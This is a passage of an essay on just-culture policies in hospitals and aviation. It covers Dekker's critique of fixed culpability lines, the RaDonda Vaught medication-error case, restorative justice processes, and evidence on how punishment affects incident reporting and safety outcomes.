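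Wachter and Pronovost used this difference in their reply, printed with Dekker and Hugh's letter. They accepted that colleagues would be reluctant to report one another, and proposed video surveillance and secret monitoring by hospital staff. A hospital that watches its staff directly relies less on self-reports, which punishment can discourage. It may still lose their trust, and Wachter and Pronovost acknowledged that hospitals must protect the openness that learning depends on.

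A third doctor, Harry Peled, asked in the same correspondence who would decide which practices were important enough to enforce. Safety advocates had pressed hospitals to keep intensive care patients' blood sugar within a narrow range, and told doctors who disagreed that they were behind the evidence. A trial then found that the tight target caused excess deaths. If hospitals had suspended the doctors who disagreed, they would have punished the ones who were right. Wachter and Pronovost replied that penalties should be limited to practices that are easy to follow, rest on strong and lasting evidence, and have not improved through other methods. They thought hand hygiene clearly qualified and blood sugar control did not. Dekker and Hugh were less sure about hand hygiene, because they thought the evidence was uncertain about when and how staff should wash.

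Hand hygiene is not always easy, either. One reader of Wachter's post for the Society of Hospital Medicine remembered days with no soap, no working sink and 27 empty foam dispensers on a single unit. A hospital has to make sure staff can clean their hands before it suspends them for failing to do so.

Hospitals can also put pressure on groups instead of individuals. *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence Utilizing Shared Accountability and Financial Incentives* describes a medical center whose departments could reclaim money from its self-insurance trust. Over 109,988 observations, adherence rose with each phase of the program, and it had been above 85 percent since January 2011. The researchers compared the center only with its own earlier record, so something other than the program may have contributed to the rise. Still, 85 percent is higher than the rate at almost any hospital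 Wachter had described. Neerukonda contrasts Wachter's approach with that of the surgeon Atul Gawande, who would hold the whole team accountable, and the center's program is closer to Gawande's.

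## Dekker's critique and the restorative alternative

Reason and Marx draw the line between blameless and culpable conduct in different places, but both assume that a careful manager who asks the right questions can find it. In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2008), Dekker argues that there is no line to find, because an act becomes culpable when people describe it and respond to it that way. He therefore thinks an organization should worry less about where the line goes than about who has the power to draw it. His later books develop the restorative alternative.

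### The case against a fixed line

Dekker begins by arguing that an act's culpability depends on how people describe it. He borrows from the criminologist Nils Christie, who held that courts, psychiatrists, teachers and priests could each describe the same unwanted act differently and deal with it accordingly. Dekker's example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. A professional college found that he had managed seven cases incompetently. Its report reached the police, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker lists other ways to see the deaths. New Zealand may have had poor arrangements for introducing foreign doctors to local practice. Surgeons may need regular skill checks like the ones pilots take every six months. The surgeon also testified that he had no regular junior staff and had to operate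 with medical students. Each description, including manslaughter, suggests a different remedy.

Dekker next argues that investigators who use a decision tree to find the right description must make a further judgment at each question. If they ask whether someone intended the consequences, they have to decide what intent is, how to prove it and whose expertise counts. If they ask whether someone knowingly violated a procedure, they have already favored the rule over the worker, although people constantly adapt written procedures to situations their writers didn't foresee. Hindsight makes it easy to say that a procedure was workable. Training that looks deficient to one observer may be better than the industry standard.

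Definitions have the same problem. An aviation industry group defined negligence as conduct below the standard "required as normal in the community", judged by what a prudent and reasonable person would do. Dekker asks how far below the standard someone must fall, and who counts as prudent. He also criticizes Marx's three categories, calling them a "three-step model of badness" in *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, a chapter in the second edition of his book *Just Culture*. He says there that sorting people's behavior this way is "only apparently simple".

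If somebody always has to judge, the important question is who. "There really is no line," Dekker writes in *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from the third edition. "There only are people who draw it." He imagines nurses whose barcode scanners can read only flat, high-contrast labels. They all start scanning a label that a colleague has pasted on the wall behind the patient, because it works and the next patient is waiting. A manager could call this a violation, a risky habit or a sensible way around bad equipment. The choice may depend on how much the hospital's risk manager fears a lawsuit, or on whether the manager's own bosses will see the incident as a sign of trouble in the unit.

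### The possible judges

Judges and jurors seldom know the work they are judging, even though courts' independence and rules of evidence make them seem a natural choice for drawing the line. In *Line Drawing*, a review of the second edition of Dekker's book, Darby (2012) retells Dekker's story of a Boeing 747 captain who almost hit an airport hotel while approaching Heathrow. He abandoned the landing and nobody was hurt. A court fined him £1,500 for negligently endangering the aircraft and its passengers, and his airline demoted him. When he told a pilot friend about the verdict, the friend laughed and said that he endangered passengers every day he flew.

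Prosecutors can also make it harder to find out what happened. After a pipeline explosion killed three people near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation while the National Transportation Safety Board was still conducting its safety investigation. According to Dekker, several of the pipeline operator's employees then invoked their constitutional right to silence with the safety investigators as well as the police. Legal protection for people who report incidents doesn't remove the problem. A 2003 European directive barred states from taking legal action against them except in cases of gross negligence, but each state's own courts decided what counted as gross negligence.

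Some countries put a judge of instruction between the prosecutor and the trial. This judge can weigh the interests of the industry and the public before letting a case go ahead, but only if someone represents those interests fairly. Other countries place an aviation prosecutor inside the regulator, where the prosecutor will understand the work. The regulator, however, may have contributed to the accident through weak oversight, and can then gain by blaming a pilot.

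Professional boards know the work too, and courts usually leave them alone. Their standards vary a good deal, and Dekker suspects that boards sometimes sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation or keep the courts out. Within an organization, he would have a separate safety department handle the aftermath of an incident, because a line manager may turn it into a performance review. He also wants peers to contribute to any decision about the practitioner's standing. He says little about the drawbacks of involving peers, who may share the habit they are judging or want to protect a friend.

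None of these candidates is both independent of the event and familiar with the work. An employer can get closer to having both by combining candidates, for example by putting an outsider on a panel of peers.

### Whether some judgments are better than others

Dekker is right that nobody can apply the word "negligent" without making a judgment, but some judgments have better support than others. Marx's technologist who forged a colleague's initials knew that the second check had not happened. A manager who concluded that she had merely forgotten it would be wrong, however much power he had. Managers could still disagree about how serious the forgery was, and no test can settle that. But there can be clear cases of both blameless and culpable conduct even if people dispute exactly where the line between them falls.

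Dekker relies on this distinction himself. He prefers judges who understand the messy details of the job, which makes sense only if that understanding helps them judge well. Even if his reason were that staff will accept informed judges' decisions, staff would accept them largely because they expect an informed judge to notice what others miss.

Dekker's argument about who has the power to draw the line also applies to his restorative alternative, because someone has to decide who was hurt in an accident, what they need and who must provide it. For example, a hospital with the power to call a nurse reckless could also refuse to count a grieving relative among those hurt.

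Dekker has a good reply, which is to claim less. He says explicitly that judging culpability is not impossible, and he objects to guidance that tells organizations they need only draw a clear line. On that reading, he is warning that people must decide which category an act belongs in, and that those people may have something to gain. The warning is correct and applies to both Reason's tree and Marx's categories, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that there is no line.

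Staff also need to know in advance what their employer forbids. It would be unfair to dismiss a mechanic for something that became unacceptable only when a panel met. Dekker answers that where the line falls will always be harder to predict than who draws it, once that has been settled. He also wants organizations to tell staff what usually happens after an incident, including whom they do and don't have to talk to. He could add that a policy against "gross negligence" gives very little notice, since few employees could say what it covers.

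These replies help, but people who know who will judge them may still not know what the judge will object to. An employer can give much better notice with specific prohibitions than with legal categories. "Never sign for a check you didn't do" leaves little to interpret, and people can learn it on their first day. Someone may still have an excuse for breaking such a rule, and a judge will have to decide whether it is good enough.

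### Several accounts of RaDonda Vaught's error

The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught, the Tennessee nurse convicted in 2022 after a fatal medication error, is a hard case for everyone in this debate. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, had suffered a brain bleed and was due for a scan. CBS News reported that doctors prescribed Versed, a sedative, because Murphey was claustrophobic. Vaught typed "VE" into an automated drug cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and chose the first result, vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles. The drug came as a powder, so she read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial, but she did not check the name on the front. WPLN's *Ex-Vanderbilt nurse found guilty of a lesser charge in patient death case* says she injected it despite multiple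 warnings.

After the medication error, RaDonda Vaught told colleagues and investigators what she had done. At the trial, the prosecutor said there had been "multiple chances for RaDonda Vaught to just pay attention". Vaught accepted responsibility but told a television station, "I don't go to work in a vacuum." The Vanderbilt Hustler, the university's student newspaper, reported both remarks. Loller reports in *Former nurse guilty of homicide in medication error death* that Vaught's lawyer argued she had acted within the norm and the hospital's systems were partly to blame.

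| Account | Evidence for it | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A crime | She missed several warnings and didn't read the front of the vial | Prosecution |
| A professional failing | An expert for the state said she violated the standard of care | Retraining, or action against her license |
| Bad equipment | The cabinet hid the sedative under another name and released a paralyzing drug after two letters | A better search function and tighter control of such drugs |
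| Bad management | Nurses said the hospital had told them to use overrides when the cabinets caused trouble | Repairing the cabinets and questioning the managers |

All four accounts can be true at once, because they describe different parts of the same event. They differ mainly on what should happen next. Some descriptions of Vaught's state of mind fit the evidence better than others. Nurses overrode the cabinets routinely, which weakens the prosecutors' argument that the override was a sign of recklessness. Vaught said that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. Choosing the wrong drug from a list looks like a slip. Not reading the label is harder to excuse, but a nurse who is already sure she has the right drug has little reason to check again, so one slip may explain several missed warnings.

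The case also supports Dekker's claim that the verdict depends on who judges. The hospital fired Vaught. The state nursing board first decided to take no further action. In September 2019, after prosecutors had charged her, the board charged her with misconduct, and it eventually revoked her license. The jury found her negligent but not reckless. The board may have learned more between its two decisions, but it was judging the same conduct. KFF Health News called such prosecutions "exceedingly rare" and noted that licensing boards and civil courts usually handle medical errors, so a nurse who made the same error elsewhere would probably not have been prosecuted.

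The law required the hospital to report the error to regulators, but it did not. It also told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes, and it reached a settlement that stopped her family from discussing her death. According to a state investigator's testimony reported by WPLN, Tennessee's health department concluded that the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but only Vaught faced charges. If an employer asks only whether the nurse was reckless, it will not learn why its staff hid the cause of a death.

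However, the criminal case also made some of the truth public. The investigator described the hospital's responsibility in open court, where the hospital couldn't keep the conversation private. But Vaught, who had spoken freely to investigators, did not testify at her trial. According to EBSCO, she apologized to Murphey's family before the judge sentenced her and said she had never regretted telling the truth. She received three years' probation. Farmer (2026) reported in *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale* that by June 2026 she had turned her error into a cautionary tale. She could have warned other nurses without a conviction.

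### Accountability without blame

Dekker distinguishes holding people accountable from blaming them, and thinks critics of no-blame policies confuse the two when they assume, as they often do, that nobody is accountable under such policies. His *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* draws on two senses of "account". People can settle an account by paying what they owe, or give an account of what happened so that others learn from it. Backward-looking accountability means finding the person at fault and imposing a proportionate penalty, while forward-looking accountability means working out what needs to change and who must change it. Dekker argues that blame can make people less accountable in the forward-looking sense, because they say less and take less part in improvements.

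One of his examples resembles Vaught's case, except that nobody was hurt. An anesthetist's drawer held a paralyzing drug next to the drug that reverses it, both in vials with yellow labels and yellow caps. At the end of an operation, he gave the patient more of the paralyzing drug by mistake. When he told his colleagues, he learned that the same thing had happened to them and that they all knew the danger, but none had spoken up. Under forward-looking accountability, the anesthetist has to report what happened and help fix it, and whoever stocks the drawer has to separate the vials.

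Dekker leaves some responsibility with the individual. However good the equipment and procedures are, a surgeon or pilot still has to make some difficult decisions alone. He calls this the "discretionary space", and he thinks people take pride in being responsible for what they do inside it. The organization should make clear where this space begins and ends. It is unfair to give people too little authority to choose a course of action and then hold them to account for the consequences as if they had been free to choose.

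*Restorative Just Culture: An Exploration of the Enabling Conditions for Successful Implementation* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) describes a worker in the Dutch defense organization whose supervisor ordered him to send dangerous goods by air without proper packing or labels. He objected six times, but the load went anyway. Inspectors happened to be at the destination when it arrived, and they issued him fifteen fines totaling up to €22,500. The authorities later withdrew the fines, but he had already suffered a burnout and needed psychiatric help, and he left the organization in 2023.

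The worker had done nearly everything his job allowed to stop the shipment. Someone who packed the goods badly without saying anything would have a weaker excuse, because authority comes in degrees and most people can at least object. The supervisor may also have been under orders or short of time, and Dekker accepts that managers can face the same impossible demands as their staff. The employer then has to trace the demand up to someone who could have changed the deadline or the resources.

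Forward-looking accountability still requires a way to deal with people who ignore what they agreed to do. Flight Safety Australia quotes an official at the country's aviation regulator as saying that just culture is not meant to be a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In his view, accountability means being answerable and prepared to reduce the risk of harm, even after an honest mistake. An employee who promises to change but does not fails that standard, and another conversation about the future may not be enough.

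### Two sets of questions

In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, Dekker contrasts what organizations ask after an accident.

| Retributive questions | Restorative questions |
|---|---|
| Which rule did someone break? | Who is hurt? |
| Who did it? | What do they need? |
| How bad was it, and what does the person deserve? | Whose obligation is it to meet those needs? |
| Which manager or authority decides? | What part does the community play in learning from the event? |

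Applied to Murphey's death, the questions on the left lead quickly to Vaught and the label she didn't read. The ones on the right start with Murphey's family, who needed the truth about how she died, which the hospital had more of an obligation to tell them than the nurse did. They also cover Vaught's colleagues, who went on using the cabinets, and Vaught herself. Dekker calls the practitioner the "second victim", because people who harm someone through an error often suffer depression and anxiety. The term may offend a bereaved family, but an employer can support a distressed nurse without equating her suffering with theirs.

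Dekker classes Marx's three responses as "shades of retribution". That fits punishing recklessness but not consoling someone who made a human error, since consolation isn't a penalty. A manager who redesigns a task after a slip is also trying to prevent future slips. The retributive and restorative approaches overlap more than their names imply, and Dekker himself says that they need not exclude each other and that an organization might combine the best of both.

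Dekker and Breakey (2016), in *‘Just Culture:’ Improving safety by achieving substantive, procedural and restorative justice*, separate three requirements because repairing relationships doesn't show whether a rule was fair or who is telling the truth. Substantive justice concerns whether the rules are fair and legitimate. Procedural justice covers how an organization determines whether someone broke a rule, who decides, and what protections the accused person has. Restorative justice aims to restore that person's standing, and to heal the injuries and repair the relationships of victims and the wider community.

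The case of Marx's technician, who labeled blood tubes at the nurses' station, shows why all three matter. Her hospital would first ask whether its rule about bedside labeling was reasonable for someone drawing blood while a patient tried to sleep. If the facts were in dispute, she would need a fair hearing before someone other than the manager who wrote the rule. The people involved could discuss repair on an agreed basis only after these steps. For Dekker and Breakey, a just culture sets the conditions under which managers may legitimately sanction staff as well as restore them. They do not deny that there is a line, and their account partly answers the complaint that staff need notice, because a fair rule is one that staff can know and follow.

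### From the first meeting to an agreed repair

There is no single restorative procedure, but published guides describe similar main steps. In the technician's case, a facilitator who managed none of the people involved would first talk to each of them separately, including the patient who had the transfusion reaction, the technician, the nurse who put down the unlabeled tube, and someone with the authority to make commitments on the hospital's behalf. The facilitator would explain what might follow and ask whether they wanted to take part. *Restorative initiatives* (Wailling, Cameron and colleagues, 2025), a paper on work in five countries, says that participation should be voluntary and that it is a myth that everyone must meet face to face. The patient could write an account instead.

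If they did meet, they would begin by agreeing on ground rules. In a restorative response that New Zealand's Ministry of Health commissioned for people injured by surgical mesh implants, participants agreed to listen and speak respectfully, share the time fairly and keep what they heard confidential (Wailling, Middleton and colleagues, *Humanising Government Inquiry*, 2026). The patient and the technician would then each describe what happened and how it had affected them. The patient might talk about being afraid of blood tests ever since. The technician would explain that she turned off the lights because they bothered the patient, who may never have known the reason.

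The facilitator would then turn to what each person needs. Dekker's checklist includes information, restitution and reassurance about prevention for the first victims, and psychological first aid, compassion and reinstatement for the practitioner. The patient might want compensation for the cost of extra treatment and proof that the hospital has changed something. The technician might need help to return to work without her colleagues treating her as a danger.

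Someone has to be responsible for meeting each need. The technician would owe the patient an honest account and an apology. *Humanizing harm* says a meaningful apology involves respectful dialogue, an acknowledgment of responsibility and action to meet the person's needs, so "I'm sorry this happened to you" would not be enough. The laboratory manager might promise a label printer at every bedside by a certain date, and the hospital might agree to pay for the treatment. They would write these commitments down and meet again to check on them. If someone learned of another wrong during the process, such as a manager having ignored earlier requests for printers, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues would start another round to address it.

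Their seven cases include two in which something like this worked. In one, a Dutch military pilot made decisions that led his commanding officer to doubt his ability. The two men talked, and the officer was satisfied and gave no formal warning. But the conversation had left out the pilot's colleagues, who also felt wronged, and gossip about him continued for months. The officer then canceled all flights and brought the squadron together. The pilot apologized for betraying his colleagues' trust and promised to do all he could to keep everyone on board safe, and they responded with understanding. Earlier research on the case found, however, that restoration was only partial and that the organization remained mostly retributive.

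In the other case, an infant with several congenital conditions died after surgery in a Dutch hospital, and the parents threatened to sue. The hospital offered them a conversation with a retired surgeon who had no connection to the hospital. He explained in plain language how fragile their child's life had been, and they came to accept that the death was a plausible outcome of the care. The medical team did not take part. The parents clearly gained from the explanation, but the hospital also avoided a lawsuit, and the published account mentions no changes it made. A skeptic could call the conversation good complaint handling.

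The authors took part in or observed most of these events and looked for conditions that helped restoration. They call the work exploratory. Seven cases can show how a restorative response might work but not how often it does.

### Power, forgiveness and people who won't take part

Restorative processes are informal, which makes it easier to talk but removes some of the protections a weaker party has in a disciplinary hearing. A technician who sits in a circle with her manager still depends on that manager for her job. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues acknowledge that retributive procedures have long had principles of fairness, such as an independent judge and a right of appeal, while nobody has established equivalent conditions for restorative ones. What people admit may also affect them in other proceedings. In the New Zealand study, one participant pointed out that someone who confesses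 to a mistake in a confidential meeting can't take a different position under cross-examination in a coroner's court.

A European airline protects crews during flight replays, in which they review recorded data from an unusual flight. A written agreement rules out any later disciplinary process against the crew, and crew members can ask almost everyone else to leave the room before they disclose something sensitive. This arrangement works because the airline gives up some of its power beforehand. The same protection would be harder to justify for conduct like the forged initials, where the employer may later need to act.

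Injured people also benefit from choosing whether and how to take part. The New Zealand program drew 260 people to its listening circles, against a forecast of 141, but 485 chose to contribute to a database of stories. One participant in a workshop for the later research recalled not being strong enough to be in the room and having more power in writing. *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, a set of workshop slides from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, describes staff as "accountable for being part of the healing, learning and improvement process". An employer could use that phrase to discipline someone who declined to attend, and participation would then no longer be a real choice.

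A restorative process can also put pressure on victims to forgive. Dekker writes that forgiveness takes time, that some victims may be unwilling or unable to forgive, and that people may end up going separate ways. Yet his checklist has a yes-or-no box for "ready to forgive?", and a manager who wants to close a case will prefer a yes. Confession and remorse can become compulsory too. A nurse whose equipment failed may have nothing to confess, and expecting her to express remorse means judging her without a hearing. An employer can reduce the pressure by treating the repair as complete when people have done what they promised, whether or not anyone forgives them.

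Sometimes the victim can't take part. Murphey was dead, and a settlement restricted what her family could say. Relatives can often speak for someone who has died, but nobody can speak with the same authority for people whom an unsafe act only endangered. In the case of the technologist who forged her colleague's initials, the colleague could speak for himself, but the patient received the right blood and so never knew of the risk. Dekker's questions cover that patient in principle, because they include people who were "potentially" hurt, but in practice the employer would have to represent future patients, and it has interests of its own.

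Restorative justice is harder to apply to someone who isn't sorry. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues count unwillingness to take part as a way in which it fails, but they note that the person may have a good reason, such as distrust of whoever is running the process, and would try to address that reason first. This is sensible advice for a frightened nurse, but it does little about one of Reason's habitual rule-benders, who may attend every meeting, apologize well and carry on as before. Dekker asks, "If you fire someone, what have you fixed?" Firing a habitual rule-bender protects the next patient and the colleagues on the same shift. The employer can still run a restorative process for everyone else, since Dekker's 2024 paper with Boskeljon-Horst and Steinmetz accepts that restorative and retributive processes can run side by side.

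### Organizations that excuse themselves

A company may embrace repair to avoid saying that anyone did wrong. Van Baarle, Widdershoven and Molewijk (2025) support the restorative approach, but in *Why ‘just culture’ needs philosophy* they warn that just culture risks becoming a management slogan. *Improving responses to safety incidents* describes how a patient may hear an organization accept "system responsibility" and conclude that everyone, including senior managers, is escaping deserved sanctions. The essay cites advocates of restorative justice who regard both "unjust absolution" and unjust punishment as obstacles to repair.

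People injured by surgical mesh in New Zealand felt much the same. According to Wailling and colleagues, they rarely accepted that "the system" was to blame and wanted someone to take responsibility. They typically blamed doctors or manufacturers, whom New Zealand law prevented them from suing. Many said that institutions had made things worse by denying their injuries. Most of the representatives who faced them saw the harm as the product of many factors beyond their control. Both sides could be partly right, since harm can have many causes and a specialist can still be responsible for telling a patient that her pain is imaginary.

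An evaluation found that the program worked for most participants, and many wrote that being heard had given them hope. The evaluation relied on a survey that about half of those invited answered, and its lead researcher had worked inside the program from the start. The program also caused some distress. One participant wrote that the circle had brought back trapped emotions for months and that there should have been personal follow-up. One interviewee said the first round of meetings had brought them closer to burnout than ever before.

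The promised repairs have gone less well than the listening. After a change in political direction, the government stopped work on stricter medical device legislation, and the injured patients had still not received a public apology when the study appeared in October 2026. Officials who took part in good faith could not commit later ministers. Participants in the research described a "fallacy of system change", in which both adversarial and restorative inquiries identify problems and solutions but nobody acts on them. An organization that wants people to trust its promises of repair should send someone who can authorize the spending, give each task a named owner and a deadline, and let the people who were harmed see whether it gets done.

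## Evidence on reporting, safety and the consistency of judgments

Reason, Marx and Dekker disagree about who deserves punishment, but they all expect people to report more when they have less to fear. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, where several countries changed their rules and counted the reports that followed.

### Protection from punishment and the number of reports

The FAA first tried to collect safety reports itself, in 1975. Its program ran for about a year without result, Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). Pilots' organizations distrusted the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or omitted data from an earlier study of near collisions. In April 1976 the FAA brought in NASA to receive and analyze the reports, and offered reporters anonymity and immunity from discipline in most cases. NASA received 1,464 reports in the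 first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the system. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason writes that reports came in at about 400 a month at the outset and totaled more than 30,000 in 1995, roughly six times the initial rate.

These figures are better evidence about how trust affects reporting than about how immunity does. The FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979, yet by 1995 pilots were filing several times as many reports as at the start. Air traffic had also grown by then, and more pilots had heard of the system. The clearest difference between the program that failed and the one that worked was who received the reports.

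British Airways required its flight crews to report safety events under their own names, but promised that it would not normally discipline anyone for a reported incident. Reason says that reports more than tripled between 1990, when the system began, and 1995. He does not compare the airline with any other, and reports usually increase as staff get used to a new system.

Reporting in Denmark fell after reports lost protection and rose after they gained it. Christensen (2007), an official of the Danish aviation regulator, recounts in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that freedom-of-information law forced the regulator to disclose the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. In 2001 parliament made reports confidential and gave most people who filed them immunity from prosecution. Flight safety reports rose by more than 75 percent over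 the next two years, according to Denmark's paper to ICAO, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports from air traffic controllers rose far more steeply, from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to an official of the Danish air traffic service quoted by the aviation industry group GAIN.

A sixtyfold increase is too large to attribute to immunity alone. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the same law made it an offense not to report. The regulator also listed events that controllers had to report, including equipment failures and small deviations from procedure. If a pilot reported an event, the controller involved was protected only if he had reported it too. The earlier fall in reporting is clearer evidence, but it shows the effect of publicity more than of punishment.

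In the Netherlands, by contrast, controllers reported fewer incidents while a prosecution was under way. On December 10, 1998, the crew of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a truck towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The planes did not collide. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes what followed. A prosecutor charged a trainee controller, the trainee's coach and an assistant. The first court convicted two of them and fined them about $450. In 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. Over the years of the proceedings, incident reports from controllers fell by 50 percent.

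That figure appears in many places, including Dekker's 2008 article and a report by Moxon in Flight International, but they all describe the same episode at LVNL, the Dutch air traffic service. LVNL (2024) says this is still one of the few cases in which an air traffic service has shown the effect of a prosecution in numbers. Brüggen and Smeitink (2014), one of whom was LVNL's safety manager, say the fall was in reports of serious incidents involving LVNL itself. Their chart begins in 2000, more than a year after the incident, and its scale stops at 45, so a 50 percent fall would be a drop of about twenty reports a year at most.

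Fear, which a small fine was enough to cause, is a more likely explanation for the drop in reporting than a fall in the number of incidents. Controllers may have had fewer incidents to report, since LVNL made 23 recommendations for fixing the problems behind the near miss. But a lasting improvement in safety would have kept reporting low, and reporting recovered after about five years. Fear could well have faded in that time, especially once a new arrangement, in use from January 2007, protected controllers who reported unintentional errors.

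In Denmark and the Netherlands, reports fell when people had more to fear, and in Denmark they rose again once the law protected people who reported. Reports also rose at a company Dekker and Laursen studied when operators began reporting to fellow operators instead of their managers. However, no one has changed only the threat of punishment, so the size of its effect remains unknown.

### Why more reports need not mean more safety

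The number of reports an organization receives is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose controllers have 1,000 incidents a year and report 10 percent of them, or 100. If safety improves until there are only 500 incidents, and trust improves until controllers report 40 percent, the number of reports doubles to 200. Someone who saw only the reports would think the airspace had become twice as dangerous. It is just as easy to mistake an absence of reports for safety when staff are too frightened to report anything.

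When Brüggen and Smeitink asked controllers at Schiphol to report every runway incursion, meaning any aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly on a runway, the number of reports went up and the executives were not pleased. The Belgian air traffic service, skeyes, received 2,029 event reports in 2025, about twenty times as many as fifteen years earlier, and calls the increase a clear sign of its safety culture. The increase may well be a sign that staff are willing to report. But they now report every event, however trivial, so the total is little evidence of whether Belgian airspace is safer.

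Reports are more informative when sorted by seriousness. At British Airways, the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Total filings more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, so pilots were probably not just hiding more incidents. The fall in serious reports is the best evidence in these figures that safety improved, although a change in how the airline graded reports could have produced the same result. The airline also scanned its flight data recorders for events outside safe limits and could have checked how many of them pilots had reported, but Reason gives no such comparison.

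Christensen reports 23 runway incursions by private pilots in Denmark in 2002, 52 in 2003, and 31, 18 and 9 in the following three years. The regulator had begun a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002, which probably made pilots more likely to report at first and more careful later. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 2002 level, so a general loss of interest in reporting doesn't explain the fall. But most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and Christensen doesn't say whether the number of flights changed.

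Reports can also lead directly to repairs. In its first quarter, NASA's system sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards, and 70 of the 108 responses described some action. Eisenbraun mentions a bulletin that led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain, though nobody can count the accidents this prevented.

Accident rates would measure safety more directly, but a single airline has too few accidents to compare from year to year. Reason instead compared airlines around the world. In 1995, a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident was 42 times higher on the worst airline than on the best. He thought safety culture probably explained most of the difference, because airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. This is a guess, since airlines also differ in their airports, weather, regulators and air traffic control, and Reason acknowledged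 that money plays a part.

### Whether programs change organizations

The largest study of just-culture programs found no benefit. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals and compared their answers with public quality ratings and a national survey of staff. Of these hospitals, 211 had adopted just culture (Physician's Weekly, 2018), but adoption was not associated with the quality ratings. In the staff survey, just over half of respondents felt that their mistakes were held against them, and the figures had improved only modestly since 2007. Managers rated their hospitals' response to error about 20 percent higher than other staff did.

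Edwards counted a hospital as an adopter if its survey respondent said it had adopted just culture. Some hospitals may have trained every manager, while others only added a paragraph to the handbook. Hospitals with poor safety records may also have been more eager to adopt just culture, which would hide any benefit. The result is therefore weak evidence against just culture done well, but good evidence that announcing a just culture achieves little. In the 33 hospitals whose respondents rated its impact as strongly positive, doctors' peer review process was somewhat better. This could mean that the program worked there, or that respondents at well-run hospitals tend to rate their programs highly.

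The most detailed study of a restorative program is *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), a conference paper by Mannat Kaur, Sidney Dekker and three colleagues. It evaluates the results and financial savings of a program at Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool region that provides community and mental health services and employs about 8,000 people. Over 18 months, the trust replaced many investigations with conversations among everyone involved in an incident, stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, and removed judgmental language from its policies. The team spent nine days at the trust, examined its records and interviewed executives, senior managers and a staff representative, but did not interview front-line staff directly.

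Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Requests for face-to-face counseling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. Reports of adverse events grew by 7 to 18 percent a year from 2014 to 2017, which Kaur and colleagues took as a sign of greater openness, assuming that the number of incidents stayed about the same. But the trust introduced the program in 2016, so some of that growth came before the program.

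The fall in suspensions is also weak evidence that the approach worked, because the trust had decided to stop suspending people. Any employer can reduce its disciplinary cases by opening fewer of them. The study did not measure whether the staff the trust spared went on to harm patients, or whether patients became safer, so it cannot show whether the decision was wise.

The researchers put the economic benefit at about £2.5 million a year. Most of it comes from the trust's salary costs.

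| Financial year | Salary costs | Corrected for acquisitions and inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | £150 million | £157 million |
| 2015/16 | £151 million | £157 million |
| 2016/17 | £163 million | £143 million |
| 2017/18 | £198 million | £154 million |

The corrected costs averaged £157 million in the first two years and about £148 million in the last two. The researchers called this a saving of about £9 million, or £4 million a year. They added about £1 million for lower legal and termination costs, bringing the total to £5 million, and attributed half of that to the restorative program.

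The researchers call that half conservative, but they give no reason for choosing it over a tenth or none. They also seem to have divided £9 million by two unnecessarily, since the difference between two annual averages is already an annual figure. Correcting this would make the estimated saving larger but no more reliable. The trust had taken over other organizations, and the corrections for this removed £44 million from the last year's salaries, eleven times the estimated annual saving. A modest error in that adjustment could have created the whole effect or hidden a bigger one. The savings they could trace to particular causes were much smaller, at about £50,000 a year from fewer paid suspensions and perhaps £110,000 from less sickness.

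The trust itself has claimed more, estimating that it had saved £1.7 million on clinical suspensions and replacement staff alone (Mersey Care, 2019). When launching professional courses that it runs with the trust, Northumbria University (2020) announced that the trust's disciplinary investigations had fallen by 85 percent and suspensions by 95 percent. Two of the trust's executives co-wrote the 2019 study. The researchers say they had no part in carrying out the program, but NHS England (2021) describes the trust as working with Dekker on a study "highlighting the economic case". These ties do not show that the figures are wrong, but they do mean that someone without a stake in the program should repeat the work, preferably at several trusts and with others for comparison.

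As of 2026, nobody appears to have run a randomized trial of a just-culture program. *Changes in Nursing Practice Among Clinical Nurses* (2025) uses a statistical model to link a stronger just culture to less distress and fewer defensive changes in practice among nurses who had been through a patient safety incident. This link may exist because nurses who recovered well rated their employers more favorably. High scores on a culture survey may not indicate better safety. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, report that organizations with worse safety outcomes scored higher on one common kind of assessment.

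### Whether assessors agree

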